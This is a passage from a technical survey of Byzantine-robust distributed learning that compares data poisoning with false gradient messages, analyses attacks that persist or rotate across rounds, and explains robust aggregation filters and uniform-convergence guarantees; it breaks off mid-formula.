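| What it corrupts | Data points | Data points | Data points | Messages, while the stored data stay intact |
| How often it acts | Once | Once | Once | In every round |
| What or whom it corrupts | Each point with probability δ | δN points, fixed in advance | δN points, chosen after seeing the sample | Up to q of m workers, chosen again in each round |
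| What it knows when it acts | The distribution and the algorithm | The distribution and the algorithm | The whole sample as well | All data and programs, the server's random bits and the model's response so far |
| Whether good samples stay independent | Yes | Yes | Yes when collected, but the adversary chooses which ones survive | Only in the first round |

The difference in the last row causes the main mathematical difficulty. A typical theorem in robust statistics assumes N independent points, of which a share δ is corrupted, and guarantees that an estimate of the mean is accurate with, say, 99% probability. The server can use such a theorem in the first round because it chooses θ₀ without using the data, so the honest gradients at θ₀ are independent. But θ₁ depends on those gradients and on whatever the adversary sent. If the workers use the same data again, their gradients at θ₁ are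 no longer independent once θ₁ is known, as Su and Xu point out.

This dependence can do damage even without an adversary. Suppose each data point is a vector of 100 entries, each −1 or +1 with equal probability, so the true mean is zero. A server with 10,000 data points first asks for their average, which by chance has length about √(100/10,000) = 0.1. The server then picks a direction and asks how far the data points lie along it on average, where the true value is again zero. If the server had picked the direction in advance, the error would typically be 1/√10,000 = 0.01. If it picks the direction of the first answer, the error is 0.1, ten times as much.

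A theorem that bounds the error at about 0.01 for any direction fixed in advance would be correct, but it would not apply to a direction chosen using the sample. Gradient descent constantly uses such directions, because it computes each update to θ from the sample. The system adversary can make this worse because it knows all the data, so it can work out where the sample is most misleading and use its messages to push θ there.

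Adding up the risks of the individual rounds also isn't enough. If a server asked 50 questions fixed in advance, each with a 0.1% chance of a bad answer, there would be at least a 95% chance that all 50 answers were good. But when earlier answers determine later questions, the calculation would have to include every θ the adversary might produce, and there are infinitely many.

If every round used new data, the gradients would again be independent given θₜ, and the existing theorems might be enough. Su and Xu contrast their setting with concurrent work that assumes new data in each round. A server with a fixed dataset could approximate this by using a different part of the data in each round. With 50 rounds, each part would contain only a fiftieth of the data, and the statistical error would be √50, or about seven, times as large. Su and Xu instead reuse all the data and prove uniform convergence,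 a guarantee that holds for every θ at once. Even new data would not stop an adversary from coordinating its errors across rounds, the problem that online robust mean estimation addresses.

If the adversary controls the same workers throughout training, an analyst can treat everything a worker sends as one large data point, and the adversary then corrupts a share δ of these points. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach in one of its proofs, where T rounds of training become m batches of T values, with q of the batches corrupted. The approach fails once an adversary that moves between workers has controlled all of them, because every batch then contains a false value.

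### Are false messages worse than poisoned data?

In data poisoning, the adversary changes the data on up to q workers before training starts, and the workers then follow their program correctly. The corruption happens once, but it affects every gradient those workers compute. A Byzantine worker can do at least as much damage, because it can invent a dataset and send the gradients computed from it. It is less clear whether its freedom to send anything else makes it more harmful. If it does not, the adversary's ability to act during training matters less than it seems.

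Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove that poisoned data can be just as harmful in personalised federated learning, where each user has a model of their own and also contributes to a shared one. Suppose an attacker can steer the shared model to some target by sending false gradients that gradually settle on a fixed value. The attacker can then get arbitrarily close to the same target with poisoned data, in two steps:

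1. Find a false personal model that would lead an honest user to send the same final gradient.
2. Label enough data points with this false model that ordinary training on them reproduces it.

In an experiment on handwritten digits, the attacker wanted the shared model to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The poisoning attack worked with 2,000 data points, while the honest users had 60,000.

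The proof requires convex losses, which have no misleading local minima, and a learning procedure that recovers a user's preferred model given enough of that user's data. Deep networks generally lack the second property, although the argument can apply to training only the last layer. Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, extend the idea to whole neural networks in a worst case, and reduce a network to random guessing by poisoning as little as 1% of the data. For the system adversary, the more important restriction is that the 2022 theorem covers only false gradients that converge, which excludes an adversary that keeps changing its messages in response to the model.

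The 2024 paper by Farhadkhani and colleagues covers robust aggregation and asks whether it is excessive to defend against arbitrary messages if the real threat is poisoned data. For a broad class of losses, they prove that poisoned data alone can force an error of order

δζ²/μ

where ζ² measures how much honest workers' gradients differ because their data differ, and μ measures how sharply the loss rises away from its minimum. They then show that a method based on the trimmed mean achieves an error of this order even against Byzantine workers, provided that δ stays clearly below 1/2. Giving the adversary arbitrary messages therefore adds at most a constant factor.

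Poisoned data are enough to stop the server from telling a corrupted worker from an honest one with unusual data. Farhadkhani and colleagues also find that when workers' data differ a lot, corrupting all the data on a tenth of the workers is worse than corrupting a tenth of the data on every worker. A worker whose data are all poisoned can look like an honest worker with unusual data, but if only some of its data are poisoned, the honest data help to reveal the poisoned part.

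### How one data point can change the attack

In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) reach a different conclusion because they study a different kind of error. Farhadkhani and colleagues measure how close training gets to the lowest possible loss. Boudou and colleagues measure generalisation error, the difference between a model's loss on its training data and on new data. They bound it using uniform stability, the most that replacing one honest training point can change the loss on any data point. A method whose result depends heavily on one point is likely to do worse on new data.

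A three-worker version of their attack shows how an adversary can exploit this with false messages. The model has one parameter θ, and the loss on a data point z is zθ, so the gradient is z. All data lie between −1 and 1. The server averages the two closest gradients, which is what smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging does with three workers. The first worker's data are all 1, the second worker's are all −1, and the third worker is Byzantine.

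The Byzantine worker sends 2. The two closest gradients are then 1 and 2, so the server discards the −1 and steps against an average of 1.5, although the honest average is 0. After T rounds with step size η, θ has moved by −1.5ηT.

Now suppose one of the first worker's n data points is 0 instead of 1. Its gradient becomes 1 − 1/n. The Byzantine worker sees this change and sends an enormous number instead of 2. The server discards that number and averages the two honest gradients, so θ barely moves. Changing one honest data point therefore changes the final θ by about 1.5ηT.

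A poisoned worker can't do this. It cannot send a gradient of 2, because no dataset between −1 and 1 produces one under this loss, and it cannot adapt to the first worker's message, because its data were fixed before training began. It can still do considerable damage. If the two honest workers hold 0 and −1 and the poisoned one holds slightly less than 1, a small change in the first worker's data changes which pair is closest. But when n is large, no choice of poisoned data can make the two final values of θ differ by much more than ηT.

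The difference grows as attackers approach half of the workers. For convex losses with q attackers among m workers, Boudou and colleagues show that poisoned data worsen stability by an amount proportional to q/(m − q). For Byzantine workers, the amount is at least of order √(q/(m − 2q)) once q reaches m/3. Ignoring constants, with 15 workers these expressions equal 0.5 and 1 for 5 attackers, and 0.88 and 2.65 for 7 attackers. Boudou and colleagues also construct data for which generalisation error is exactly proportional to instability, so the gap in stability carries over to performance on new data.

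The evidence that Byzantine attacks do more harm than poisoning is weaker when there are fewer attackers. When q is below m/3, Boudou and colleagues have an upper bound of order √(q/(m − q)) for Byzantine workers but no proof that attacks can do that much harm. In numerical tests with 15 workers, their Byzantine attack caused more generalisation error than the worst poisoning at every q from 1 to 7. It remains open whether the gap for small q is a constant factor or larger.

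Boudou and colleagues argue that neither of the earlier papers contradicts their result. The 2022 equivalence concerns ordinary averaging, which has no protection against attackers. The 2024 comparison lets honest workers draw new data in every iteration, whereas Boudou and colleagues, like Su and Xu, consider datasets fixed before training. Their example also relies on Su and Xu's assumption that the system adversary can read the honest messages and change its own in response.

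The gap may be smaller in Su and Xu's setting, because the honest workers in the example hold opposite data, while Su and Xu assume that all data come from the same distribution. Boudou and colleagues acknowledge that earlier analyses under that assumption found similar error rates for poisoned data and Byzantine messages. All three comparisons keep the set of attackers fixed, so they do not measure what an adversary gains by changing which workers it compromises.

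Boudou and colleagues suggest closing the gap with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that would let a worker prove that its gradient was computed from data it committed to in advance, without revealing the data. A Byzantine worker could then do little more than a poisoned one. Switching workers would also become less useful, because an adversary that took over a new worker in round 30 would still have to send the gradient of the data that worker had committed to before round 1, or fail the check.

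## What does the adversary gain from many rounds?

An adversary that could act only once would be easier to contain, so a server might train with a single round of messages. Each worker would find the d parameters that best fit its own data and send them in one message, and the server would combine the m answers into one. *A review of distributed statistical inference* (2023) describes this one-shot approach. If every worker has plenty of data, the plain average of the answers can be nearly as accurate as an answer computed from all N data points at once.

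A single Byzantine worker can move that average anywhere, so Yin and colleagues take the coordinate-wise median of the answers instead. Their method accepts any loss, but they could prove a guarantee only for quadratic losses. *Byzantine-robust distributed one-step estimation* (2023) reports that some one-shot methods also perform poorly with nonlinear models.

### Why the server has to ask repeatedly

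The main obstacle to one-shot methods is the amount of data on each worker. Su and Xu explain that these methods need n to be much larger than d, while in practice n is often much smaller. Combining many answers removes random errors, but not an error that all the workers share. *Distributed Statistical Estimation and Rates of Convergence in Normal Approximation* (2017) makes the same point about averaging, which works well only if the bias of each local answer is small enough.

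Suppose 1,000 workers each hold 100 data points, and the model predicts a number as a weighted sum of 1,000 measurements. Suppose also that the measurements are independent standard Gaussians and the outcomes contain no noise. The 100,000 data points together determine the weights exactly, but each worker has only 100 equations for 1,000 unknown weights, so infinitely many solutions fit its data perfectly. If each worker picks the shortest solution, it recovers only the part of the true weights that lies in the 100 directions its data cover, which is on average a tenth of the true weights. The average of all the workers' solutions is therefore close to a tenth of the true weights, and adding more workers would only bring it closer to that tenth.

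The server could multiply by ten in this example, but in general it has no such simple correction. *One-Shot Federated Learning* (2019) proves a lower bound on the error of every one-shot method. Ignoring logarithms and factors that depend only on d, the bound is

1/(√n · (mB)^(1/d))

where B is the number of bits each worker may send. With 20 parameters, halving this bound by adding workers alone would take about a million times as many of them.

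Gradients avoid the problem because the average of the workers' gradients at θ is exactly the gradient on all N data points, however few each worker holds. But a gradient only describes how the loss changes near the current θ, so the server has to request new gradients after each step. Su and Xu warn that this close interaction "gives the adversary more chances to foil the learning process". Maric and Abbas show that if only some workers take part in each round, a longer run also makes it more likely that Byzantine workers will form a majority in at least one round.

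Extra rounds help the server too, but they do not reduce every kind of error. *Variance Reduced Median-of-Means Estimator for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Inference* (2021) analyses a method that starts from a rough estimate and improves it repeatedly. Each round multiplies what remains of the initial error by about d√(ln n/n). With 10 parameters and 100,000 data points per worker, this factor is about 0.11, so the initial error soon becomes negligible. The error bound also contains a term for the Byzantine workers, of order δ√(d/n), which extra rounds do not reduce.

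### A small error that never averages out

A model with one parameter is enough to show why such an error persists. Let the loss be

F(θ) = μθ²/2

so the best θ is 0 and the true gradient is μθ. Take μ = 0.1, σ = 1 and δ = 0.1. In every round, the Byzantine workers shift the server's estimate of the gradient by b = σ√δ, or about 0.32, which is roughly what a good robust aggregation rule may let through. If they always push θ upwards, the server's average update is

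θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(μθₜ − b)

The parameter stops moving when μθ = b. This resting point is b/μ, or about 3.2, and the excess loss there is

b²/(2μ) = δσ²/(2μ) = 0.5

With a step size of η = 1 and a start at the optimum, training drifts away as follows:

| Rounds under attack | Average θ | Excess loss at that θ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 2.06 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 2.78 | 0.39 |
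| 50 | 3.15 | 0.49 |
| No limit | 3.16 | 0.50 |

The adversary does 100 times as much damage in the long run as in one round, although it never sends a larger error. But it has to keep attacking. If it stopped after the first round, the true gradient would shrink the error by a tenth in every later round, and almost none of it would remain after 50 rounds.

Unlike the adversary's influence, honest noise has no preferred direction, so smaller steps reduce its effect. If all 100 workers are honest, the mean of their gradients has a standard deviation of 0.1, and with η = 1 this noise keeps θ moving around the optimum, with an average excess loss of about 0.0026. Reducing η to 0.1 lowers that loss to about 0.00025. But the resting point b/μ doesn't depend on η, so smaller steps only slow the drift the adversary causes.

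The damage also depends on the shape of the loss. If μ is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the true gradient counteracts the bias less, so the resting point moves to 32 and the excess loss rises to 5. Training is therefore most vulnerable along directions where the loss is nearly flat.

One remedy is to reduce the noise in honest workers' gradients. If every worker averages over a batch of B data points, σ² and the excess loss both fall by a factor of B. Dorfman and colleagues calculate that B would have to grow in proportion to T to make the bias small enough, so each worker would compute on the order of T² gradients. For 1,000 rounds, that is about a million gradients instead of a thousand. A worker with a small dataset can't do this, because it runs out of new data once B reaches n.

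### Attacks that stay within the honest noise

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small, consistent changes to workers' messages are more effective than large ones. Early work on defences had mostly assumed that attackers would have to send messages far from the honest ones. In every round, the compromised workers report roughly the honest average plus a modest shift in every parameter. Because some honest workers are even further from the average, robust aggregation rules treat the false messages as normal. The attackers don't need to see the honest messages, since they can estimate the average and the spread from the data on the workers they control.

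Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their network classified 59.6% of the test images correctly when every worker was honest. They then compromised a fifth of the workers and shifted each parameter by one standard deviation. Bulyan, one of the defences they tested, selects a group of messages by applying Krum repeatedly, then takes a form of trimmed mean of them.

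| How the server combines messages | Loss of accuracy | Accuracy that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Plain averaging | 28% | about 43% |

The losses must be relative to the original 59.6%, because a fall of 66 percentage points would be impossible. Random guessing would achieve 10%.

Plain averaging did best because the honest messages diluted the shift. Krum did worst because it uses a single message, which often came from an attacker, and it lost a third of its accuracy with only 5% of workers compromised. Averaging is still unsafe, because one extreme message can ruin it. The published version of *A Little Is Enough* reports that fewer than a quarter of the workers, acting together, can halve accuracy on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100.

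Baruch and colleagues also tested how sensitive training is to a persistent shift. When every worker shifted every parameter by half a standard deviation, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 28.4% on CIFAR-10 but only from 96.1% to 89.0% on handwritten digits. They attribute the larger drop to CIFAR-10 being a harder task, on which honest workers disagree more and attackers therefore have more room to shift the parameters.

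Limiting the size of the error is not enough to ensure progress, as Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) explain in *Fall of Empires*. Gradient descent makes progress only if the combined message has a positive inner product with the true gradient, i.e. points in broadly the same direction. Near the optimum, the true gradient shrinks towards zero but the noise in honest workers' messages remains, so even a small error can reverse the direction. In the example above, this happens whenever θ is between 0 and 3.2, where the true gradient is smaller than the bias.

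The median can fail in this way with only five workers. Suppose three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which differs from the honest average by only 0.2 but has the opposite sign, so the server moves θ the wrong way. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta prove that when honest workers outnumber Byzantine workers by one, attackers can reverse the median's average direction if every entry of the true gradient is small enough. With 12 attackers among 25 workers, the threshold is about 0.29 standard deviations of the honest noise.

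Krum is vulnerable to small false messages for a different reason. Identical messages are each other's nearest neighbours, so attackers that all send the same vector get a good score if that vector is not too far from the honest ones. In another of the paper's examples, six honest messages average about 0.22, three attackers send −0.1, and Krum selects −0.1.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta ran experiments on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, of which 12 were Byzantine in the tests of the median and 11 in the tests of Krum. Both defences failed, and training with the median stopped making progress even when the attackers sent only zeros. The Byzantine workers were picked at random again in every round, so the compromised set changed during training. But the median and Krum keep no information from earlier rounds, so neither would have done better if the same workers had attacked throughout.

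Earlier tests had made both rules look safer. Yin and colleagues changed the labels on the attackers' data, which probably produced false gradients on both sides of the honest ones. Blanchard and colleagues used a very large vector in the opposite direction, which Krum easily rejects.

### Why consistency matters

The attack that does the most harm in one round may not do the most harm over a whole run. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) measured how often existing attacks reversed direction. They trained a model on handwritten digits with the trimmed mean and added one fake worker for every five genuine ones. In one attack, for almost the first 1,000 rounds, only about 10% of the entries in a false message changed sign from one round to the next, and the model's error rate was high. Later the share rose above 40%, the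 attack began to undo its own effects, and the model recovered.

Xie, Fang and Gong had their attackers choose one random direction at the start and push the model that way in every round. A defence might remove most of the push in any one round, but the remainder added up over many rounds. They report that this attack broke eight defences, in many cases leaving the model no better than random guessing.

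These attackers also gained information over many rounds. They could not see the honest workers' data and did not know which defence the server used, but the server sent them the updated model in each round. They could therefore tell whether the model was moving in the direction they wanted, and they reduced the size of their messages if it was not. Su and Xu's adversary does not need to experiment like this because it already knows the server's program.

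Some persistent attacks do little damage. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator*, Argyrou, Bahroun and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise fires in images from indoor cameras, with one attacker among five workers. Under a subtle attack, Krum selected the attacker's message in about 35% of rounds, yet the model's balanced accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 95.4%. The attack may have done less harm because the attacker could not see the honest messages and the workers trained only the last two layers of the network.

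Argyrou and colleagues also tested a history-based method that sums each worker's deviations across rounds. A steady bias adds up in proportion to the number of rounds, while honest fluctuations partly cancel, so the method could remove the attacker after about 6 rounds of one subtle attack and 17 of another. Krum, which evaluates each round separately, never removed it. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) likewise treats small biases that accumulate as a weakness of robust aggregation rules used on their own.

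### A limit for every method that ignores who sent what

A better aggregation rule can't solve this problem by itself. Karimireddy and colleagues prove a lower bound for every permutation-invariant training method, meaning one whose result stays the same if someone shuffles the workers' names in each round. This includes every memoryless method, as well as methods in which the server stores all past messages but not who sent them.

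For any such method, there is a loss with curvature μ on which the expected excess loss after T rounds is at least of order

δσ²/μ

The bound does not fall as T increases. In the example above, δσ²/μ is 1 and the attack leaves an excess loss of 0.5. Pushing steadily in one direction is therefore enough to cause damage of the order that, by the theorem, no permutation-invariant method can avoid in the worst case.

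The proof describes two worlds that look the same to the server but have different best parameters. In world A, every worker is honest, but a small share p of gradients are unusually large. In world B, honest workers never produce large gradients, but Byzantine workers send fake ones.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | μθ²/2 − σ√p · θ | μθ²/2 |
| Best θ | σ√p/μ | 0 |
| Honest messages | μθ − σ/√p with probability p, otherwise μθ | Always μθ |
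| Byzantine messages | None | μθ − σ/√p, as often as chance would produce it in world A |

The large gradients might come from the data of patients with a rare disease, for example. The server needs these gradients in world A to learn anything about the disease, but if it trusts them in world B, it learns about a disease that doesn't exist. The gradients in world A have variance σ²(1 − p), so they satisfy the usual assumption that honest noise has a variance of at most σ².

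Karimireddy and colleagues set p = δ/6. With σ = 1, δ = 0.1 and μ = 0.1, one gradient in 60 is large, and the best θ is about 1.29 in world A and 0 in world B. A trimmed mean discards the large gradients and settles at 0, which is right in world B but leaves an excess loss of about 0.083 in world A. A plain average settles at 1.29 and has the same excess loss in world B. The best compromise is halfway between 0 and 1.29, where the excess loss is about 0.021 in both worlds.

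Running the training for longer doesn't help the server determine whether the large messages are honest. More rounds only give it a more precise estimate of how often large messages occur, and that rate is one in 60 whether they are honest or not.

The factor of 6 ensures that the adversary can keep up the imitation. In some rounds of world A, more than the average number of large gradients appear by chance, and the adversary in world B can copy them only if it controls enough workers. The proof therefore requires

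q ≥ 4(1 + ln T)

which is 41 Byzantine workers for 10,000 rounds. This condition is cautious. With 100 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, the theorem formally covers only the first four rounds. But a direct calculation shows that more than ten large gradients would appear in the same round only about once in a million rounds, so the adversary could almost certainly maintain the deception for a thousand.

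### Why moving defeats memory

Suppose the server records each worker's messages for 600 rounds, again with 100 workers and one message in 60 being large. In world A, each worker sends about ten large messages. In world B, if the compromised set is fixed, the ten Byzantine workers send about 100 each and the other 90 send none. The server can identify the attackers from this record, so a history-based method, such as averaging each worker's gradients over time, can do better than the lower bound.

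The adversary can remove this clue by changing which workers it compromises from round to round. In each round of world B, it picks at random which workers will send the large messages. Over 600 rounds, each worker sends about ten of them, as in world A. The complete record then looks the same in both worlds, so the lower bound applies to every method, no matter how much history it stores. The adversary uses fewer than two workers per round on average, but it has to keep changing them.

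This argument assumes that honest workers compute gradients from new random data in every round. In Su and Xu's setting, an honest worker uses the same n data points throughout, so a worker with unusual data sends unusual gradients every time. The adversary can then imitate world A, where a few honest workers hold unusual data, without changing which workers it compromises. The same few Byzantine workers pretend to hold such data in every round. Even a record of the whole run would not be enough to tell the two cases apart, so some error is unavoidable in their setting even if the compromised set never changes.

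The remaining error shrinks when workers hold more data. If every worker uses all n of its data points, σ² is the variance of the average gradient over those points and falls in proportion to 1/n. Memory could not have this effect, because a worker that recomputed its gradient at the same parameters would get the same result.

### How much can memory save if the attackers stay the same?

*Online Robust Mean Estimation* (Kane, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023) measures the value of memory in a simpler problem. Suppose a company asks the same users to rate a series of new features, and has to estimate a typical user's rating of each feature before it sees any ratings of the next. A share δ of the accounts are fake, and the same accounts are fake throughout.

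Each user's ratings form one long vector, with a separate block for each of the T rounds. The adversary sees all the vectors and replaces a share δ of them, which is strong contamination. The algorithm then receives one block at a time and must immediately estimate its true mean. If eₜ is the size of its error in round t, the total error is

√(e₁² + … + e_T²)

An offline algorithm, which sees all the blocks before it answers, can keep the total error to some amount E. If an online algorithm treats each round as a new problem, the fake users can cause an error of E every time, and the total is E√T. The algorithm of Kane and colleagues uses what it has learned about each user and achieves a total of order E ln T. Ignoring constants, the totals compare as follows:

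| Method | Total error | T = 100 | T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimate in each round | E√T | 10E | 100E |
| Online, with memory | E ln T | 4.6E | 9.2E |
| Offline | E | E | E |

After 10,000 rounds, the average squared error per round is less than 1% of what it would be without memory. If the only assumption is that the honest data have variance at most 1 in every direction, E is of order √δ, the same as the bias in the quadratic example. If the honest data also have thin tails, like a Gaussian, and the same known variance in every direction, E falls to order δ√(ln(1/δ)). For δ = 0.1, these expressions are about 0.32 and 0.15.

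The algorithm begins by giving every user the same weight. After each round, it uses all the data sent so far to lower the weights of users whose data make the whole sample unusually spread out. It then estimates the latest mean with the new weights. Honest users sometimes lose weight too, but in total they lose no more than the fake users do, so the total weight removed over all rounds is at most of order δ.

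Carrying the weights forward doesn't prove the result by itself, because the weighted averages of all the blocks so far could be accurate overall and still have their entire error in the newest block. If that happened every time, the total error would again be E√T. Kane and colleagues rule this out by showing that the estimates for earlier blocks can change substantially only if the weights do. The algorithm can remove only a limited amount of weight, and each large new error uses up some of the attackers' remaining influence, so they can't keep causing such errors.

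When the data in different rounds are independent, the factor of ln T is unnecessary. Kane and colleagues give another algorithm whose total error doesn't grow with T. In its simplest version, every answer is yes or no. The algorithm groups users by all their previous answers, calculates the average new answer in each group and takes a median of these averages, weighted by group size. To cause an error, fake users must distort at least half of the groups by weight, which concentrates them in fewer groups for the next round. But the number of groups doubles each round, so the number of users the algorithm needs grows exponentially with T. Kane and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can avoid both the growth in error and the exponential sample size.

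All these improvements depend on the fake users staying the same in every round. If the adversary could control different users in each round, it could spread the false answers across all users so that none had a suspicious record. When the rounds are independent, earlier answers would not help decide whom to trust, and the total error would again grow like √T.

*Robust Online and Distributed Mean Estimation Under Adversarial Data Corruption* (Yao and Sundaram, 2022) studies a setting in which no data source is completely reliable. Each machine in a network receives one new data point at a time, and the adversary can replace up to a share η of the points that each machine has received so far. The machines all estimate the same fixed number, so they can combine data from many rounds. Even so, the error bound for the paper's simpler algorithm depends on η and does not shrink to zero over time.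 For η = 0.01, the bound is at least 4.8 standard deviations of the data, which is loose in practice.

### How training differs from answering a fixed list of questions

In Kane and colleagues' problem, the company tests the same features in the same order whatever it concludes about them. The adversary has to write all its false data before the first round, although it can see every honest answer in advance.

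In training, each update determines where the workers compute their next gradients, so the adversary can influence the honest messages indirectly. For example, it could push the model towards parameters where honest workers' gradients differ more from one another, which would make malicious messages harder to detect. The quadratic example doesn't include this advantage because the noise in its honest messages is the same at every θ. A guarantee for data that exist before the first round doesn't automatically cover it either.

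Errors also count differently in the two problems. Kane and colleagues count every round equally because the company acts on every estimate. They point out that in distributed training only the final model needs to be good, so a method can tolerate errors in earlier rounds. In the quadratic example, an error of 0.32 in round 1 shrinks to less than 0.002 after another 50 honest rounds, while the same error in the last round stays at 0.32.

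## Can a model still be learned if the compromised workers change every round?

If the adversary can compromise different workers each round, identifying the compromised workers in round 3 doesn't reveal which ones will be compromised in round 4. Su and Xu therefore use a memoryless method. In every round, the server limits the error that any q workers can cause, and the true gradient shrinks the errors left over from earlier rounds. They prove that, under certain conditions, the model ends up close to the best one even if every worker has been compromised at some point during training.

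### One round of the method

Each round follows the usual loop of distributed training. Every honest worker computes its gradient at θₜ over all n of its data points. Instead of averaging the m messages, the server passes them through a filter, which returns a single estimate G(θₜ) of the true gradient, and then updates the model:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · G(θₜ)

The step size is η = μ/(2L²), where μ and L are the lower and upper limits on the curvature of the average loss F.

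Because n is small, a full gradient takes little computation. Using every data point also makes the honest messages agree as closely as the data allow, so false messages can do less damage.

Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant published the filter in 2018 as a way to estimate a mean from a single corrupted sample.

### How the filter exposes false messages

False messages that shift the average also increase the spread in the direction of the shift. Suppose a share δ of the workers send messages that lie a distance x from the honest average, all in the same direction. These messages move the average by δx and add about δx² to the variance in that direction. Let s² be the variance of the true gradients in the direction where they vary most. If the server allows at most a·s² of extra variance, then x can be at most s√(a/δ), and the average moves by at most s√(aδ).

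Checking the variance in single directions matters when there are many parameters. Suppose there are 5,000 workers and 100 parameters, and the honest messages have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A typical honest message is then √100 = 10 away from the honest average. If 50 Byzantine workers send the honest average plus 10 in one direction, their messages are no further away than typical honest ones, so a test based on distance does not detect them. But the variance in that direction rises from 1 to about 2. If they send the honest average plus 30, it rises to about 10.

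The server knows neither the honest average nor the direction of the attack, so the filter has to look for both:

1. Give every worker a weight cᵢ of 1.
2. Approximate each message by a weighted average of all the remaining messages. Choose these averages to make the leftover differences small, and find the direction (or mix of directions) in which the differences are still largest.
3. Let τᵢ be the squared difference for worker i along that direction. If Σ cᵢτᵢ is at most 8ms², stop and return the plain average of the remaining messages.
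4. Otherwise, multiply each cᵢ by 1 − τᵢ/τ_max, where τ_max is the largest τᵢ. Drop every worker whose weight is now 1/2 or less and go back to step 2.

Step 2 limits how much any one message can count in an average. With 5,000 workers and δ = 0.01, each average has to include at least 4,918 messages. The 50 Byzantine workers therefore can't make one another's messages look trustworthy by sending identical false ones, as is possible under Krum.

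The messages at a distance of 10 would pass this filter, because its threshold allows a variance of about 8. They would move the average by 0.1, which is exactly s√δ. The messages at a distance of 30 would trigger step 4. Their τᵢ would be nearly 900, the largest, so their weights would fall to zero in one pass. A typical honest worker would lose about a thousandth of its weight.

Honest workers with unusual data lose more weight, but the filter limits how much honest workers lose in total. It removes weight only when the sum in step 3 is above 8ms², and honest workers contribute at most 2(1 − δ)ms² to that sum, so at most a quarter of the weight removed in any pass comes from them. In the example, the filter drops at most 32 of the 4,950 honest workers, however many passes it makes.

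Su and Xu prove that if q is at most m/4, the result differs from the average of all m true gradients by at most a constant times s√δ. That average includes the gradients that the Byzantine workers should have sent, which still exist because the adversary can't alter stored data. The guarantee holds for any choice of q workers and any false messages, so it holds even if the adversary sees the gradients before choosing which workers to control.

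In practice, the server doesn't know s, because the spread of the gradients depends on how far θ is from the best model. Su and Xu give another stopping rule that needs only q. Under this rule, the server stops when another pass would leave too few workers, which in the example means fewer than 4,918. The error is still of order s√δ.

### The trouble with reusing data

The strength of the filter's guarantee depends on s. Standard theorems show that the true gradients are unlikely to spread out much at a θ fixed in advance, but the theorems don't cover θ₁ and later models, because those models depend on the data that the workers reuse.

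Linear regression shows what an adversary could exploit. Suppose each data point consists of 100 independent standard Gaussian measurements, w, and the model predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of them. Leaving out the noise in the outcomes, the gradient on one data point is

w · ⟨w, θ − θ*⟩

where θ* is the best θ and the brackets denote an inner product. If θ is a distance of 1 from θ* in a direction chosen without looking at w, this gradient typically has a length of about 10. If θ lies in the direction of w itself, the length is about 100. An adversary that knows the data can try to steer θ towards such places, where honest workers disagree more.

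Su and Xu point out that a robust gradient method published by Prasad and colleagues in 2018 requires an accurate gradient estimate at every θ, but its proof covers only one given θ.

### One bound for every model at once

Su and Xu solve the problem with uniform convergence: with high probability, the filter's estimate is accurate at every θ in the search region simultaneously. There are infinitely many such θ, so the proof uses a grid:

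1. Cover the region with a finite grid of models, chosen without looking at the data.
2. Apply a standard kind of bound at each grid point, and make the chance of failure so small that the sum over the whole grid is still small.
3. Show that gradients change too little between neighbouring grid points to matter.

For linear regression with 100 parameters, 100,000 data points split 20 to a worker, and a search region of radius 10, the formulas in the proof give a grid with a spacing of about 0.0004 and up to 10⁴⁶⁸ points. The argument still works with a grid this large because the error depends on the natural logarithm of the number of points, which is about 1,078.

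Such small failure probabilities required a new inequality for random matrices. Gradients often have heavier tails than a Gaussian, even in linear regression, and the best existing inequality gave a bound of order √(md) + d. Su and Xu reduce this to √m + d, ignoring logarithmic factors. With m = 5,000 and d = 100, the two expressions are about 807 and 171. But the new bound also multiplies d by (ln d)³, which is about 98 here, so it improves on the old one only in much larger problems.

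The result is that, with probability at least 1 − 3e^(−√d), every θ in the region satisfies

‖G(θ) − ∇F(θ)‖ ≤ C · (A‖θ − θ*‖ + √(q/N) + √(d/N))

where C is a constant and A = √(q/N) + √(d/N) · ln²(Nd).

Whether this bound holds depends only on the N data points, which exist before round 1. If it holds, it applies throughout the region, whichever q workers the adversary chooses in each round and whatever path it forces θ to take there. The risk that the bound fails does not accumulate over rounds, so the guarantee does not weaken as training gets longer.

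The rest of the proof resembles the one-parameter example of a steady attack, except that part of the error in G shrinks with the distance to θ*. That distance falls quickly until the true gradient and the remaining error balance.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem needs these assumptions:

- The curvature of the average loss F lies between μ and L in every direction, with μ ≥ 1. The lower limit makes F strongly convex, so it has a single minimum.
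- Gradients on individual data points are sub-exponential, meaning that very large values are exponentially rare. This must be true of the gradients at θ* and of how much they change as θ moves away from it.
- The gradient on each data point changes at a limited rate as θ moves. This rate, L and the radius of the search region may grow with N and d, but no faster than a polynomial.
- The numbers of workers satisfy 4q ≤ m ≤ e^(√d).
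- There are enough data: N ≥ c·d²·ln⁸(Nd) and N ≥ cq, for a sufficiently large constant c.

Then, with probability at least 1 − 3e^(−√d), the error after every round t is at most a constant times

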